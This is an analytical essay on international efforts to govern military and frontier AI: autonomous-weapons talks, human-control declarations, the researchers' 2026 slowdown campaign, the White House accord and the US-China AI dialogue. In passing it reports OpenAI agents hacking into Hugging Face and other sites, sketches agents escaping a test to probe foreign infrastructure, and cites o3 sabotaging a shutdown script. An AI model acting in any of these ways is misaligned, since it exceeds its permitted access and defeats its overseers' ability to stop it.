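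States that want a treaty could negotiate it somewhere else, as they did with the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Germany, France and Britain joined it and destroyed their stocks. The United States and Russia did not join, and in 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore have a real effect in Europe but leave out the countries building the most of them.

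AI researchers called for a ban in an open letter in 2015. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns for a treaty, complained after the conference that states had settled for discussion "for the 14th year in a row." None of the governments that opposed binding rules is known to have changed its position because of the researchers.

### Promises about human control

Governments have agreed more readily on statements without legal force. In February 2023 the United States issued a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it revised that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The endorsing states say they will test their military AI systems, check that they comply with international law, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that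 behaves in unintended ways. An army could do all this and still use weapons that choose their own targets. The revision dropped the first version's call for human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

The Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in the same month. Both the United States and China supported its short call to action. About 60 states endorsed a more detailed text in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed, and the United States and China did not. The texts had become more specific, which may have deterred some governments, but the change of administration in Washington also explains part of the decline.

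In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement does not cover AI that warns leaders of an incoming attack, though a false warning could lead a president to order a launch by mistake.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed a broader rule at their meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. (SI stands for "super intelligence," the Trump administration's name for AI.) The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling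 for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi said AI should always remain under human control, but does not mention military operations.

Even as Bessent describes it, the rule requires very little, because no army launches a major operation without a human involved somewhere. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, asks whether one person could approve a whole operation or a commander would have to confirm each attack. If approving the operation is enough, a general could order an offensive and leave thousands of drones to choose targets for a week.

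| Statement | What a state says it will do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Review, test and oversee military AI, and be able to switch it off | Whether a person approves each attack |
| REAIM texts, 2023–2026 | Use military AI responsibly, with people accountable for it | How to apply this to a particular weapon |
| Biden–Xi, 2024 | Keep people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | AI in warning systems |
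| Trump–Xi, 2026, as Bessent describes it | Involve a person in every major military operation | What "major" and "involve" mean |

None of these statements is legally binding or provides for verification. They can still be useful if government officials cite them when objecting to a plan, but no state is publicly known to have canceled a weapon because of one.

### The calls to slow down

The researchers' campaign of 2026 was mainly about the pace of frontier AI, and only indirectly about weapons. An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" came out in July. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published by Anthropic's Dario Amodei on September 12, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate globally. The same month, Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and others published a joint paper.

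Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. If the companies are in an assurance game, such promises make it easier for each to hold back. But evaluators don't slow a company down unless it acts on what they find. Coordinating on speed requires the other leading companies to take part, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested within days that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

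The campaign had one advantage over Szilard's 1945 petition and the 2018 Google letter, which came from people who did not run the organizations they wanted to restrain. In 2026, the leaders of two of the most important AI companies said publicly that the field was moving too fast. But they kept building the systems they warned about, and both had argued that democracies must stay ahead of China, so a government could reasonably wonder which of the two warnings to act on.

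More company researchers spoke out in the autumn. On November 22 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people might lose control of superintelligence. He had earlier warned Congress about China's spending on AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Congress has not passed such a law.

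### Trump's answer

Trump rejected the idea of slowing down. By September 14, according to Axios, he had said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Later that month he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes," CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). His reason was the rivalry with China. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he was reluctant to add guardrails that month because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

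On September 29 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

The accord's outside auditor somewhat resembles Amodei's embedded evaluators, and the signing came seventeen days after his essay. The essay may well have influenced the accord, but the companies and the White House had other reasons to act that month, above all the public alarm after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Crediting Amodei would require an earlier draft without the auditor, or an official's statement that the essay changed the plan, and neither has become public. The researchers did not get what they wanted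 from Trump on how fast AI should advance, the question that gave the campaign its name.

By November Trump sounded slightly less hostile to rules. After meeting Xi, he said guardrails, "at least on a minimal basis," were a positive thing, but that the two had not discussed definitions, according to *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* on the Czech site iDNES.cz. During the same trip he said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

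### The dialogue with China

Trump and Xi announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents at their Washington summit in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' statements, which are almost identical, except that the American text uses "SI" where the Chinese one uses "AI." In both, the governments promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits," but neither statement limits what either country may build.

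An incident channel could be valuable even without such limits. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and start probing the computers of a Chinese power company. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States and might treat it as the start of an attack. American officials could use the channel to tell them quickly which agents were responsible and how to block them. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Christopher LaRoche noted that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate.

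The channel would work badly if the two governments doubted each other's messages, and they might, because a government that had attacked on purpose could also claim that an agent had escaped. They could reduce this problem by reporting small incidents early and sharing logs that the other can check. They would first have to decide what counts as an incident and who answers the messages, and the September statements do not settle either question. Bessent described the channel in a speech on November 10 but did not say whether it was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

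He said he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command." This would be a modest start on the shared safety research that some researchers had proposed. Abiri wrote in the Chinese magazine Caixin on November 24 that the governments should go further and discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

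The two governments had set the next session for November. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that they had confirmed the 27th as the date. By early December there was no clear public report that the session had taken place or that either side had canceled it.

### What was already under way

The order of events suggests that the researchers' campaign pushed the two governments into talking. The letter came out in July, the essay in early September, and the agreement on September 25. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* opens by placing the announcement "after weeks of growing calls" for stricter regulation.

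But the July letter cannot have caused the decision to talk. Trump and Xi had already agreed on a new round of AI safety talks at their Beijing summit in May, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). The Biden administration had also met with China on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. The first session of the new dialogue took place before the September summit, as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, the two countries' chief trade negotiators, led it.

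The campaign could still have affected what the governments put into the September agreement, in particular the incident channel, but hacking by OpenAI's agents is a likelier cause. OpenAI had acknowledged that the agents had hacked into outside websites, including an Australian government portal, and officials in any country could see that the next target might be Chinese. Researchers at METR and elsewhere helped establish what the agents had done at Hugging Face, so they may have influenced the agreement more through their technical work than through their appeals.

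In his November speech, Bessent said that the two countries had begun the work "at President Donald Trump's direction" and that it would prevent misunderstandings between them, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Officials usually credit the president, so this is weak evidence against the researchers' influence. But neither Bessent, in the reported parts of his speech, nor the other officials quoted about the dialogue cited the letter, the essay or the paper.

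Scientists had a clearer effect on the nuclear test ban, because Eisenhower had asked them a technical question. Trump and Xi have not publicly asked scientists such a question. If the dialogue continues, the most obvious subject to ask them about is model testing.

### The case against an AI treaty

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Michaela Dodge, a scholar at a conservative defense institute, and the physicist Michael Hochberg argue that the United States should not want any agreement. They give four main reasons.

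- The United States would obey a treaty because its courts enforce the law, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own side did not.
- China is behind in frontier models and chips, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up.
- Inspectors can count missiles, but the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with no change that they could see.
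- Germany violated the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union violated its arms control agreements, while the democracies complied.

They conclude that the United States should deny China chips, cloud access, software and skilled people, and move "as quickly as possible." They disclose that Claude largely wrote their section on the current state of AI, which includes much of the argument about verification.

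The Soviet biological weapons program strongly supports their argument, but their German example shows a different problem. They acknowledge that the other powers knew about the German violations and lacked the will to respond. Better inspections would not have helped, and an AI treaty would need an answer to the same problem. They also leave out agreements that worked for a long time. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty, which by then had kept the missiles out of Europe for more than twenty years.

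Their argument about China's motives depends on China cheating successfully. If both countries really stopped, the United States would keep its lead for as long as the agreement lasted, which gives China a reason to refuse. So the second reason adds little to the first, and both depend on how well each side could detect a violation.

Dodge and Hochberg are right that nobody can tell what a model is for by looking at a data center from outside. But they also say that computing power cannot be inspected or capped, even though their own policy depends on tracking chips. They admit that restricted chips get past the present controls, and cite a case in Singapore in which three men allegedly lied about where servers containing such chips were going. Controls can slow a rival down even if some chips get through, whereas a treaty needs checks that catch any violation large enough to matter. A limit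 on only the largest training runs would be the easiest kind to check. Dodge and Hochberg have a much stronger case against a treaty that tried to regulate everything an army does with AI.

They also say little about what would happen if both sides raced. They mention an experiment in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when it was told to allow the shutdown. They take this as a sign that AI is starting to protect itself. That ought to count against going as fast as possible. Xi and Trump have both said they want people to stay in control of AI, but neither has accepted a limit to achieve that.

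Former US officials quoted by Chow in July argued that talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, even if China might cheat. China also learns about the United States from them, so each government has to decide what its negotiators may reveal. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future," The Straits Times reports. He also suggests that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve the discussions. If he is right, Trump may become less willing to talk as Chinese models catch up.
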